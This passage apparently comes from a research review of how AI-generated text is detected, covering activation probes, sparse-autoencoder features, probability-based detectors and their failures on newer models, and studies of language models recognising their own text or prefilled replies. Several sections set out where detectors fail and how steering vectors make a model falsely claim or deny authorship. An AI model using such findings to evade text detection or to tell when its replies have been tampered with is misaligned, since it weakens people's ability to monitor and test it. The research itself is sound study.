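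Vishnyakov and Gaintseva's reading model, GPT-Neo, is a base model from 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. It can't have learned what the output of ChatGPT, Claude, PaLM 2 or Llama 2 looks like, yet they could use its activations to separate these models' texts from human ones with AUCs of 0.998 or more. As the previous section argued, a probe on such an old model most likely relies on features the model learned for other purposes, perhaps formality or sentence structure.

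The distinction between synthetic and human text can also be decoded from models without post-training. It was easier to decode from the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B than from the post-trained version, with worst-case AUCs on unfamiliar genres of 0.94 and 0.87 respectively. The two versions of Google's Gemma-3-1B were about equal. Training a model to write assistant replies therefore doesn't seem to make the distinction easier to decode.

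Vishnyakov and Gaintseva also mention an older approach that detects synthetic text from the topology of attention maps instead of from the residual stream. An attention map records how strongly each token draws on every earlier one, and these detectors treat the pattern of connections as a shape.

*LLM Self-Recognition* provides evidence that at least some of these probes measure more than how predictable a text is. A linear classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B separated the model's own short summaries of 8,192 news articles from summaries written by the BBC with an AUC of 0.99, even without access to the article or the prompt. Perplexity gave an AUC of 0.48 under the same conditions, no better than guessing. But every human summary came from one news organisation, so the classifier may have learned the BBC's house style.

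### Which model wrote the text

If the activations reflect a writer's habits, they should also help tell models apart. Quaremba and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the activations for texts from different generators. Each generator formed its own cluster, which split further into synthetic texts and their human counterparts. The method shows local groupings well but distorts distances, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

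*LLM Self-Recognition* includes a controlled experiment on a different problem, identifying which copy of a model wrote a text. The experimenters steered each copy with its own random vector as it wrote, changing only 0.3% of the dimensions. A small neural network then predicted the writer at every token from the activations that the text produced in the model, and the majority prediction was the final answer. With two copies of Llama-3.1-8B and new prompts, the F1 score (which penalises both missed and false attributions) was 99%. With the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, it was about 85%.

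This shows that a small change to a writing model's internal state can leave traces that a reading model's activations preserve, much like the planted variable in Jerpelea's experiment. Ordinary models may not leave equally clear traces, because the experimenters created the difference between the copies and trained the classifier to find it.

### What the signal consists of

A probe gives a single score without explaining it. *Sparse autoencoders* offer a way to break an activation into parts that people may be able to interpret. A model seems to represent more properties than its vectors have dimensions, so it stores them in overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation $x$ from only a few of them:

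$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, each entry of $f$ is the strength of one *feature*, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero.

Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied ready-made dictionaries of about 16,000 features per layer to Google's Gemma-2-2B. They added up each feature's strength over a text and trained a classifier made of many decision trees on the totals. It did better than the same kind of classifier trained on the raw activations, and layer 16 worked best. Only 1 to 2% of the features, or roughly 160 to 320, contributed.

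Some features worked for most generators and genres, often just by being active or inactive anywhere in the text. Others worked only for one family of models or one genre. To find out what they do, Kuznetsov and colleagues read the texts that activated each feature most strongly. They also steered Gemma along each feature's direction while it wrote, and had GPT-4o describe how the output changed:

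| Feature | Where it helps detection | Effect on Gemma's writing when strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| 3608 | most genres and generators | long sentences with many clauses |
| 4645 | most genres and generators | confident claims, even speculative ones |
| 8264 | GPT-3.5 and later models | repeats the same points |
| 12390 | scientific abstracts | complicated syntax |
| 6513 | finance | unnecessary background |
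| 14953 | medicine | formal, academic tone |

These descriptions are rough. When Kuznetsov and colleagues read the texts that most activated feature 14953, they found second-person advice ("you should"), which is not typical of academic writing. A public database of features links feature 3608 to mathematical expressions and feature 4645 to diabetes. Still, the features the researchers interpret all correspond to ways of writing, and none corresponds to AI authorship as such.

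The steering experiment shows that the features affect the style of the text Gemma produces. It doesn't test whether Gemma treats a text with these features as machine-written when reading it. The experiment therefore supports the first section's claim that the model uses stylistic information, but not the claim that it uses information about authorship.

Some of the signal comes from how people assembled the datasets. In the collection that Kuznetsov and colleagues used, human-written texts often have stray spaces before commas, probably left over from processing. GPT-4o's texts almost always contain blank lines between paragraphs, and texts from GPT-NeoX, an older model, often have ellipses of more than three dots. Few of the features that respond most to these oddities matter for detection. One exception is feature 8689, which is among the best for detecting GPT models and also responds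 to the long ellipses.

An informal experiment compared the activations of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, with text counts as a way to detect synthetic text. It trained linear classifiers on the first 49 tokens of scientific abstracts, half written by people and half by GPT-3.5. On 2,000 new abstracts, accuracy was 92.4% using the model's activations, 94.4% using sparse-autoencoder features, and 90.9% using counts of *n-grams* (short sequences of words or characters). The activations therefore classified only about 30 more abstracts correctly than the counts did.

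The most useful features in GPT-2 were often close to n-grams. One was active on the noun after "this" or "the" at the start of a sentence, as in "This paper" or "This study". This supports the idea that stock openings explain the high scores on very short texts. Another feature seemed to respond to grammatical mistakes and was more common in human writing. For many of the top 16 features, counts of eight related n-grams separated synthetic from human text as well as the feature did.

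Vishnyakov and Gaintseva viewed the activations more favourably, concluding that the directions capture more than surface features. They wrote search patterns to count recognisable chatbot habits, such as em dashes, connectives like "Moreover", and words like "showcase". A classifier on these counts had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.91 on DetectRL and 0.76 to 0.82 on MIRAGE, a benchmark of generated, polished and rewritten texts. Their full detector was 9 to 12 points better on DetectRL and 13 to 24 points better on MIRAGE.

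But a hand-written list of habits is a weak baseline. On the same DetectRL tests, a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored between 0.98 and 1.00, nearly as high as the detector. Almost all of the 9 to 12 points therefore comes from regularities that are missing from the list but that a text-only classifier can also learn.

Vishnyakov and Gaintseva also translated their directions into words for four reading models. They passed each direction through the model's final step, which turns activations into next-token scores. "Endeavors", "utilization" and "utilizing" appeared on the synthetic side for all four models, while casual words such as "anyway" and "basically" were common on the human side.

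The lists also show a pattern that the paper doesn't discuss. The human side includes "organise", "analysed", "programme", "licences" and "bloke", while the synthetic side includes "color", "behaviors" and "favorable". DetectRL's news articles come from the BBC, so the directions may partly separate British from American English. That difference would help distinguish ChatGPT's text from the BBC's, but not from an American journalist's.

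### One direction or many regularities?

These results could mean that a model has one direction for machine-written text that applies across genres and generators. They could also mean that each probe combines whichever stylistic regularities separate its training texts, and that these regularities overlap from one dataset to the next.

Quaremba and colleagues provide support for the first reading. They compared directions learned from 16 datasets and found them closely aligned within each benchmark and moderately aligned across benchmarks. They don't claim to have established a universal direction. Even moderate alignment is more than chance would produce, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular. However, two probes for formality might align just as well, and the comparison doesn't include such a control.

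Vishnyakov and Gaintseva tested transfer between benchmarks, which is more demanding. They trained their detector on only 500 pairs from MIRAGE, each with a human text and a version that GPT-3.5 had polished. Without further training, it averaged an AUC of 0.94 across 13 tests from DetectRL, compared with 0.87 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same pairs. In the opposite direction, from DetectRL to MIRAGE, a large RoBERTa model did slightly better than the detector (0.92 against 0.89), so the ability to transfer is not unique to activations.

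Their results for single genres show where transfer weakens. These are the AUCs when GPT-Neo reads the texts, with the training genre on the left:

| Trained on | Abstracts | News | Stories | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| News | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Stories | 0.87 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Reviews | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Transfer is good between abstracts and news and between stories and reviews, but clearly worse between news and stories. Every value is far above 0.5, so all four genres have something in common. The rest seems to depend on how similar the genres are. The loss also depends on the reading model. With the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, no value falls below 0.94. Laubrock reports a direction that reverses between genres.

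The clearest evidence against a general "machine-written" direction comes from text by base models, which have no chat training. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva trained their detector on MIRAGE, where the synthetic texts come from a chatbot, and tested it on RAID with a threshold at which it wrongly flags 5% of human texts. It caught 71% of the texts by chat models but only 10% of those by base models such as GPT-2. When they trained it on RAID, it caught 99.7% of both. Base-model text is therefore easy to separate from human text, but the direction learned from chatbot text misses most of it. The direction that transfers between the benchmarks looks more like one for assistant-style prose, which many chatbots share because developers train them in similar ways.

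Kuznetsov and colleagues found something similar with single features. Their two most general features did worse than chance on text from older models such as Flan and T0. Detection was hardest for student essays and restaurant reviews, where the models imitated ordinary human writing.

To decide between the readings, researchers would need to vary authorship and style independently. People could write some texts plainly and others in the polished manner of a chatbot, and chatbots could write on the same topics in both their default style and a casual one, all at matched lengths. The researchers would train a probe on the plain human texts and the default chatbot texts, then test it on the other two groups. The casual chatbot texts should score higher than the polished human ones if the probe detects authorship (AUC above 0.5), and lower if it detects style (AUC below 0.5). An AUC above 0.5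 could still reflect subtler stylistic traces, so the researchers should also use the conditional probing that Hewitt and colleagues propose to check whether the activations add anything to the best text-only classifier on the two test groups.

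## Detectors built on token probabilities

Activation probes need labelled examples, and a probe can learn any feature that happens to distinguish the synthetic examples from the human ones. Another family of detectors needs little or no training and uses only the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens in a text, on the theory that synthetic text fits a model's predictions unusually well.

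### From average surprise to probability curvature

The simplest detector of this kind averages the log probability that a model assigns to each token and labels the text synthetic if the average is high. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee et al., 2023) tested it on news articles by people and on continuations that five models wrote from the articles' first 30 tokens. Each model scored its own continuations. The AUC averaged 0.83 across the five models. It was 0.86 for GPT-2 but 0.77 for the much larger GPT-NeoX.

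Average surprise also depends on the subject, since a recipe is easier to predict than a poem, whoever writes it. DetectGPT therefore compares each text with altered versions of itself. A second model, T5, blanks out two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone and fills the gaps with its own words. After 100 such rewrites $\tilde{x}_i$, the score is

$$d(x) = \ln p(x) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \ln p(\tilde{x}_i)$$

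If the scoring model wrote the text, the wording tends to lie near a local peak of probability, so most edits make it less probable. Edits to human-written text can raise or lower its probability. Mitchell and colleagues show that $d$ approximates the curvature of the log-probability around the text, meaning how sharply it curves downwards. The average AUC on the same news articles rose to 0.97, but detection got worse when a model other than the scoring model wrote the text.

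Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, replaced the rewrites with the alternatives that the model itself considers at each position. If $s_t$ is the surprise of token $t$, $H_t$ the model's entropy just before it, and $V_t$ the variance of the surprise it expects there, the score is

$$d(x) = \frac{\sum_t (H_t - s_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t V_t}}$$

A positive score means that the text's average surprise was lower than the entropy of the model's predictions. Computing the score takes only one pass through the text and was 340 times faster than running DetectGPT. Across five generators, entropy alone had an AUC of 0.50 and average surprise alone had 0.87, but their difference reached 0.99.

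Bao and colleagues report typical scores of about 3 for synthetic text and 0 for human-written text. When a model samples from its own probabilities, surprise and entropy are equal on average, so the resulting text scores 0 on average. Human-written text should also score about 0 if the model is well calibrated on it, which pretraining encourages. Synthetic text that scores 3 must therefore be more predictable to the scoring model than text sampled from that model's own probabilities.

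One likely cause is that generators often run with sampling settings that discard improbable tokens. Mitchell and colleagues found that sampling only from the most likely tokens that together made up 96% of the probability raised the AUC of detection by average surprise on news from 0.83 to 0.92. These detectors may therefore be partly measuring the sampling settings rather than anything the generator learned.

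### Binoculars

A detector usually sees a text without the prompt that led to it. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the answer will be surprising to any reader who hasn't seen the request. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, deal with this by dividing a text's surprise by the surprise that a second model's predictions would lead one to expect. Write $p_t$ for the next-token probabilities of a base model, Falcon-7B, and $q_t$ for those of its post-trained version, Falcon-7B-Instruct. The score is

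$$B(x) = \frac{-\sum_t \ln q_t(x_t)}{-\sum_t \sum_v p_t(v) \ln q_t(v)}$$

Dividing the numerator and the denominator by the number of tokens gives the logarithms of the text's perplexity and its *cross-perplexity*, respectively. The denominator is the total negative log-probability that Falcon-7B-Instruct would assign, on average, if Falcon-7B chose each token.

For a small example, suppose that every position has the same three candidates. Falcon-7B gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and Falcon-7B-Instruct gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected surprise is −(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.93 nats. The score then depends on how the writer chooses among the candidates:

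| How the writer chooses | Average surprise | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from Falcon-7B's probabilities | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Samples from Falcon-7B-Instruct's probabilities | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Always takes the likeliest token | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Human-written text scores about 1 on average, and Hans and colleagues label anything below 0.901 synthetic. When GPT-4 wrote about the capybara, its text had an average surprise of 2.20, which is high for either human or machine text. But the expected surprise was about 3.0, and dividing 2.20 by that gives a score of only 0.73, so the text is labeled synthetic.

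In the original tests, Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000. It was less reliable on some newer output, missing 75 of the 129 texts that Hans and colleagues obtained from GPT-4 in March 2024.

### Performance in 2026

The comparison by Quaremba and colleagues shows how much the results now depend on the benchmark. Each cell gives the lowest and highest AUC on four subsets:

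| Benchmark | Average surprise | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectRL | 0.58–0.89 | 0.68–0.86 | 0.87–0.97 |
| RAID | 0.69–0.79 | 0.74–0.89 | 0.90–0.95 |
| MultiSocial | 0.58–0.79 | 0.63–0.79 | 0.71–0.81 |
| TSM-Bench | 0.43–0.52 | 0.43–0.61 | 0.49–0.63 |

On TSM-Bench's Wikipedia tasks, all three perform close to chance. The fine-tuned RoBERTa did much better on the same texts, so they do contain cues. Perhaps a chatbot that continues or summarises a Wikipedia article keeps much of its content and tone, and the human-written articles are also easy to predict.

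These detectors are also less accurate on text from newer generators. Chen and Khisti (2026), in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, used GPT-2 Large from 2019 as their default scoring model. Binoculars had an AUC of 0.97 on text by Llama-2-13B and 0.50 on text by GPT-5-Chat. Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.98 to 0.43. Using Qwen-3-32B as the scoring model recovered part of the loss, raising Fast-DetectGPT to 0.85 on GPT-5-Chat's news texts and 0.70 on its stories. But a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave only 0.49 and 0.35, so a newer scoring model is not always better.

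Averaging also discards the order of the tokens. Chen and Khisti found that GPT-5-Chat's tokens have almost the same mix of high and low surprise as human-written text, but in a different order. Language models tend to return to a very predictable token straight after a surprising one. Their detector, SurpMark, sorts surprise into six or seven levels and counts the transitions between levels. It then compares these counts with those from 300 human-written and 300 synthetic reference texts. Its AUC on GPT-5-Chat was about 0.8.

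Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify another problem with averages in *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*. Most tokens are routine for people and machines alike. They ranked each token by how many alternatives the scoring model rated as more probable, and compared the logarithms of these ranks. The gap between human-written and synthetic news was 1.59 among the least probable 15% of tokens and 0.45 at high-probability positions. So when a detector based on averages fails, the model's predictions may still differ between the two kinds of text.

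### The memorisation confound

Human-written text also has low surprise for a model if it appeared many times in the training data. Hans and colleagues scored 11 well-known texts, and three were classified as synthetic. One was the US Constitution, which had an average surprise of 0.67 and an expected surprise of 0.88, giving a score of 0.76. Dividing by the expected surprise partly corrects for familiarity, because the models' predictions are also more confident on familiar text. "Blowin' in the Wind" had about a third of the average surprise of an unreleased Bob Dylan song (1.12 against 3.30), but both were classified as human-written, with scores of 0.92 and 1.01.

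When a detector treats low surprise as a sign of synthetic text, human-written text that is familiar to the model looks synthetic, which lowers the AUC. Familiarity could instead raise the AUC of a classifier that learns from labelled examples. If the human-written texts come from old web pages and the synthetic ones are new, the classifier can separate them by how familiar they are to the model. This concern applies to activation probes and to SurpMark, which uses labelled reference texts.

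Chen and Khisti tested whether SurpMark works only when the scoring model has seen the human texts in training. They used GPT-2 Large to score synthetic texts from GPT-J and GPT-Neo and human-written answers from Dolly, a collection released in 2023, four years after GPT-2 Large. SurpMark's AUC was 0.93 for GPT-J and 0.95 for GPT-Neo. With a 2024 Qwen model, which could have seen the human answers in training, the AUC was 0.91 and 0.93. SurpMark therefore doesn't need a scoring model that has seen the human texts.

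They also measured how much surprise changes from one token to the next. In the test set, the average change on the human answers was 2.86 nats with GPT-2 Large and 2.80 with Qwen, compared with 2.06 on synthetic text with Qwen. Familiarity may have made the human answers look slightly more synthetic, but the effect is small compared with the difference between human and synthetic text. The two scoring models also differ in size and training, which may explain even this small effect. Both generators date from 2021, so the test doesn't show how much familiarity matters when the synthetic text comes from a current chatbot.

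### How well any detector could do

The overlap between the two kinds of text limits every detector, whatever it measures. Let $m(x)$ and $h(x)$ be the probabilities that a machine and a person produce text $x$. The *total variation distance* between them is

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |m(x) - h(x)|$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. If a detector wrongly flags a share $f$ of human-written texts, it can catch at most a share $f + \mathrm{TV}$ of synthetic ones, and never more than all of them. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derive the resulting limit on the area under the curve:

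$$\mathrm{AUC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

At a TV of 0.5, no detector can have an AUC above 0.875, and at 0.1 the limit is 0.595. Sadasivan and colleagues concluded that detection gets harder as models write more like people.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but point out that a detector often has more than one sample. If all the posts from one social media account come from the same source, the TV between whole collections of posts approaches 1 as the number of posts grows. They put the number of samples needed for an AUC of $\varepsilon$ at the order of

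$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{TV}^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$$

where TV is the distance for a single sample. Halving that distance therefore quadruples the number. The same argument applies to longer texts if each sentence counts as a sample, although related sentences provide less new evidence than independent ones. This is the accumulation of log-odds from the mixture argument, seen from the detector's side.

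*Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to chatbots that write some sentences exactly as a person would. If such sentences make up a share $\alpha$ of a chatbot's text, detection needs $1/(1-\alpha)^2$ times as many independent sentences, or four times as many when $\alpha$ is one half.

The limit also gives a minimum TV of $1 - \sqrt{2(1-\mathrm{AUC})}$ for any AUC that a detector achieves. On the TSM-Bench task where RoBERTa reached 0.94, the minimum is about 0.65. The two kinds of text are therefore far apart, and Binoculars did poorly there because it uses the evidence badly. Chakraborty and colleagues note that the best possible detector compares $m(x)$ with $h(x)$ directly. Nobody knows either distribution exactly, and Binoculars substitutes two related models for them.

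The same limit applies to any internal representation of authorship, since a model's activations hold no more information than the text.

### From detection to representation

If an external classifier trained on labelled texts can tell synthetic from human-written ones, the texts contain cues to their origin, though those cues may be quite specific. In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026) trained a small classifier on people's and ChatGPT's answers to questions and tested it on local news. It wrongly flagged one of 1,199 human-written articles but caught only 46% of the synthetic ones. They found that detectors often relied on chatbots' habit of urging the reader to act, and that a detector could mistake formal human-written Wikipedia prose for synthetic text. Since the researchers supplied the labels, such a classifier's success doesn't show whether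 a model trained without labels learns the same distinction.

A probability-based detector shows somewhat more, because nobody trained the scoring model to distinguish the two kinds of text. Its success shows that the model's predictions depend on the cues. But the model only outputs probabilities for the next token. The researcher looks up the probability of the token that actually came next, averages the surprise over the text, compares the average with an expected value and chooses a threshold. A table of how often one word follows another would also give lower surprise for stock phrases. In Binoculars, neither Falcon model computes the final score, which requires probabilities from both.

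The success of Fast-DetectGPT is some evidence that the model does not fully use any judgment it makes about a text's origin. A model that recognised synthetic text early and adjusted to it would become more confident about later tokens. Its entropy would fall until it matched its surprise, and the rest of the text would add nothing to the score. If the gap between entropy and surprise persisted through a long text, the model would still be overestimating how unpredictable the writer was. It might still hold information about the text's origin, but it would not be fully using that information in its predictions.

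## Internal signals that a text is the model's own

A model reading its own text has access to the probabilities that produced it, unlike an outside detector. It might recognise the text because it finds it predictable, or because it learned in post-training what its own writing is like. Three linked studies, mostly of Meta's Llama 3 models, look for signs of either explanation in a model's answers, its activations and the confidence of its predictions.

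### A vector for "I wrote this"

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) had the post-trained model Llama3-8B-Instruct summarise articles and continue texts that people had begun. They then showed it one text at a time, along with the source and the writing instructions, and asked whether it had written the text. The table shows how often the model gave a higher probability to "Yes" for its own text than for the human one, where guessing gives 50%.

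| Texts | Post-trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Summaries and extracts from Wikipedia | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of varied texts | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The post-trained model did better than chance on everything except the Wikipedia texts, while the base model never did. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the model learned its own style during post-training, when it was exposed to its own outputs.

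The model may instead have learned the style of AI assistants in general. In another test, it saw two texts and had to choose the one it had written. It could often tell its own summaries from those of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, but its summaries also tended to differ from theirs in length. After the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could barely distinguish its writing from that of other assistants, although it could still distinguish it from human writing.

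The model also made little use of predictability. Its own continuations had lower perplexity than the human ones in 99% of pairs, so choosing the more predictable text would have identified its own writing almost every time. Yet the correlation between the texts' relative perplexity and the model's choice was only −0.04.

To find out what the model used to tell the texts apart, Ackerman and Panickssery collected 290 pairs in which it had correctly recognized its own text and said the human one was not its own. They subtracted the model's average activation on the human texts from its average activation on its own texts. They then removed from this difference any component associated with answering "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", or with pronouns such as "I" and "he". At the last token before the answer, the resulting vector corresponded to words like "my", "I" and "match", and its opposite to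 words like "their" and "different".

When Ackerman and Panickssery added the vector at layers 14 to 16 of the model's 32, the model claimed to have written every text, and when they subtracted it, the model denied having written any. Removing the vector's component at layer 16 cut the share of texts that the model claimed from about 50% to under 30%, regardless of who had written them, but had no effect on unrelated tasks such as recognising a person's name. Adding the vector only to the tokens of the text, and not at the answer position, also worked.

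These interventions show that the model uses the vector when it answers, but not that the vector detects authorship. In the 290 pairs, the true author and the model's answer always agreed, so the difference between the averages also contains the decision to answer "me". Adding that decision could make the model claim authorship even if it didn't recognize the text. When a question described Optimus Prime as a humanoid robot, the model with the vector added even answered that it was Optimus Prime.

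The vector explained little about the model's answers on unaltered texts. The model's own texts activated it slightly more than human ones, but this activation correlated only weakly with the model's answers (0.11 to 0.14 in magnitude), accounting for 1 to 2% of their variation. Deleting the vector's component from the texts made the model less confident of the right answer in 53 to 58% of trials, compared with the roughly 50% expected from an irrelevant change.

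The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, while those that activated it least were rude or highly technical. The vector therefore seems to respond partly to an assistant's typical tone. The base model's own texts also had higher activation along the vector, but this was unrelated to its answers. Post-training apparently connected this already decodable information to the question of authorship.

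A direction built from the texts' true authorship labels behaves quite differently from one built from the model's correct answers. Laubrock shifted models' representations of texts along the authorship direction. In 11 of 17 tests, this changed the models' answers about who wrote the texts no more than control directions did. In the other six, the answers moved the wrong way.

### Greater confidence on the model's own replies

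A model might also process its own text differently without being asked about it. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five post-trained models answer the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?", and then had each model read all five sets of replies. They measured the entropy of the reader's next-token predictions, averaged over each reply. Every model had the lowest entropy on its own replies.

Each of the five readers had its lowest entropy on its own replies. If one model's replies were just easier to predict, all five readers should have had their lowest entropy on those replies. If each reader's lowest value fell on a random set of replies, there would be a 1 in 3,125 chance that all five readers had their lowest value on their own.

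A model's entropy doesn't have to be lower on its own text than on other models' text. The base version of Llama had almost the same entropy on all five sets of replies, and there was no gap in models with about 2 billion parameters. At 70 billion parameters, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on a model's own replies than on the others', which is like having 10 to 33% fewer equally likely options at each token.

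These gaps measure recognition better than the figure in the paper's abstract, which puts entropy three to four times lower on on-policy text than on off-policy text. In several of the paper's measurements, the off-policy text comes from the web, so it differs from chat replies in topic and register and lacks the conversation format. Entropy could therefore fall because the model is in a conversation, regardless of who wrote the reply. The comparison between the five models used the same questions for all of them.

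Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested OLMo-3, an open model, at successive stages of its training. Some of the effect appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, and direct preference optimisation, in which it learns to favour the better of two replies. This surprised them because both methods are off-policy, meaning that they train the model on text it did not generate itself.

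They suggest that the effect might reinforce itself. Post-training makes a model more confident about assistant replies, so its own replies contain more tokens to which it assigns high probability. If those tokens make it still more confident, its entropy falls further. Reinforcement learning, which does train a model on its own output, might produce a different kind of recognition, but their experiments don't show whether it does.

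### How surprise changes the next prediction

This explanation requires unsurprising tokens to increase a model's confidence, which Asvin G. and Lindsey tested directly. They gave Llama-3.1-70B a fixed context and recorded the entropy $H$ of its next-token prediction. They then appended one token with surprise $S$ and recorded the entropy $H'$ of the following prediction. They repeated this with 20 tokens for each context, ranging from the most probable to quite improbable ones. The results followed a roughly straight line:

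$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

Since $H$ is the model's expected surprise, $S - H$ is the token's *excess surprise*. The sensitivity $a$ is how strongly entropy responds to excess surprise, and $\beta$ is the change in entropy when the token is exactly as surprising as expected.

For example, if $a$ is 0.1, $\beta$ is zero and the model starts with an entropy of 1 nat, a token with a surprise of 3 nats raises the entropy to 1.2 nats, while one with a surprise of 0.2 nats lowers it to 0.92 nats.

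The post-trained model's sensitivity was similar in conversations and on web text, and close to the base model's on web text. This response to surprise therefore seems to come from pretraining. The constant $\beta$ was close to zero for both models on web text but strongly negative in conversations, where entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

This drop might mean that the model recognises its own turn. A simpler possible explanation is that all the conversation measurements came from the start of a reply, where the first word can determine much of what follows.

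To find how the model represents surprise, Asvin G. and Lindsey sorted its activations into bins by how surprising the latest token had been, then averaged each bin. The averages formed an ordered curve. Steering towards the low-surprise end of the curve lowered the model's entropy, and steering towards the high-surprise end raised it. The model therefore uses its representation of surprise as well as encoding it.

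They found a similar curve for the entropy of the upcoming prediction, but steering along it across a range of 0.93 nats changed the model's actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in conversations and 0.06 nats on web text. Decoding the two quantities alone would have given no reason to expect this difference.

When the post-trained model read its own chat text, these curves mostly kept the shape they had in the base model but pointed in different directions. On web text, they stayed much closer to the base model's curves. An observer could perhaps use this change to tell when a model is on-policy, but here too the texts differed in format as well as author.

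Surprise can explain at least part of the entropy gap without any representation of authorship, because the model reading the text only has to compare each token with its own predictions. Excess surprise averages zero on a model's own text. Another model's text is likely to contain more tokens to which the reading model assigned low probability, and each of these raises the reading model's entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey say that surprise accounts for only part of the effect and leave the other causes open.

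### Noticing a prefilled reply

A model might also recognise its own text by comparing it with what it was about to say. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked for an explanation of why some food is interesting and left the choice of food to the model. The post-trained Llama chose the same food much more consistently than the base model did, and the same was true for sports, philosophers and five other subjects. The post-trained model had apparently chosen a topic, or at least strongly favoured one, before its first word.

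They then disrupted this choice. They asked the model to describe haggis and used the first few words of its answer, such as "Haggis is", to prefill its reply to the open request for a food. The model had written these words itself, but they were off-policy in the new context. Its entropy over the rest of the reply was higher than when the same words followed the haggis question. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the abstract and the plotted results both show higher off-policy entropy. In the base model the pattern reversed, probably because being given a topic removed most of its uncertainty about what to write.

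The model could also report a prefill. Asvin G. and Lindsey told it there was a 50% chance that they had written the beginning of its reply, and asked it to finish the reply and then give a verdict. To see what the verdict depended on, they used a form of patching. The attention mechanism stores two vectors for each earlier token, a *key* and a *value*, and uses them at later positions. After the model finished its answer, they replaced the stored vectors for the user's question with those from a different question.

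When the model had freely chosen to write about pizza, for example, they swapped in the vectors from the haggis question. In all eight subjects, such a swap made the model report a prefill that had never happened, at least at some timings. In five subjects, they also prefilled the reply to an open request and then swapped in the vectors from a question that matched the prefill. The probability of the answer "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99 before this swap and fell below 0.01 after it, except for chemical elements, where it fell to 0.16.

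Next, they split the swap's effect into two parts, one within the directions that represent surprise and entropy and one outside them. The first part left the verdict unchanged, while the second reproduced the full effect. The model's explicit reports therefore don't rely on the surprise signal that changes its entropy. These reports also seem to arise only when needed, since the swap worked even just before the model began to analyse its reply.

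Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its reply with an intention stored in the tokens of the question. But the swap replaces everything the model has stored about the question, including the word "haggis". Even a reader with no access to an intention could notice that a reply about pizza doesn't answer a request to describe haggis. The experiment shows that the verdict depends on how well the reply fits the question, but not whether a stored intention is involved.

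An earlier experiment in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* comes closer to isolating an intention. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked about the word, the models usually said it was an accident. But Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted it as intended if Lindsey had added a vector for "bread" to its activations before the prefill. Adding the vector after the prefill did not have this effect.

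The visible words were always the same, so the answer depended on the model's earlier internal state. The vector might still have worked by making bread seem relevant to the sentence, without creating anything like a plan to say "bread". The vector worked best slightly past the middle of the network, while those in Lindsey's other tests of introspection worked best about two-thirds of the way through.

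Recognition can also affect a model's behaviour without the model reporting it. In experiments on newer models, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan et al., 2026) found a correlation of only 0.08 between how well models detected prefilled text and how often they departed from the position in that text.

### Recognition across personas

Post-training mainly shapes the Assistant, the character a model plays by default, but the same model will write as a pirate or a professor if instructed to. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the drop in entropy was strongest for the Assistant. Asvin G. then asked whether explicit claims of authorship also depend on the persona.

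G. had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarise 30 news articles as each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a dragon and Shakespeare. The model then played each persona, and also the Assistant, and judged who had written the summaries, answering "Me" or "Someone else". When it played a persona, it gave "Me" an average probability of 0.78 for that persona's own summaries. As the Assistant, it gave "Me" a probability of 0.89 for the librarian's summaries but only 0.05 for the pirate's, although it had written both.

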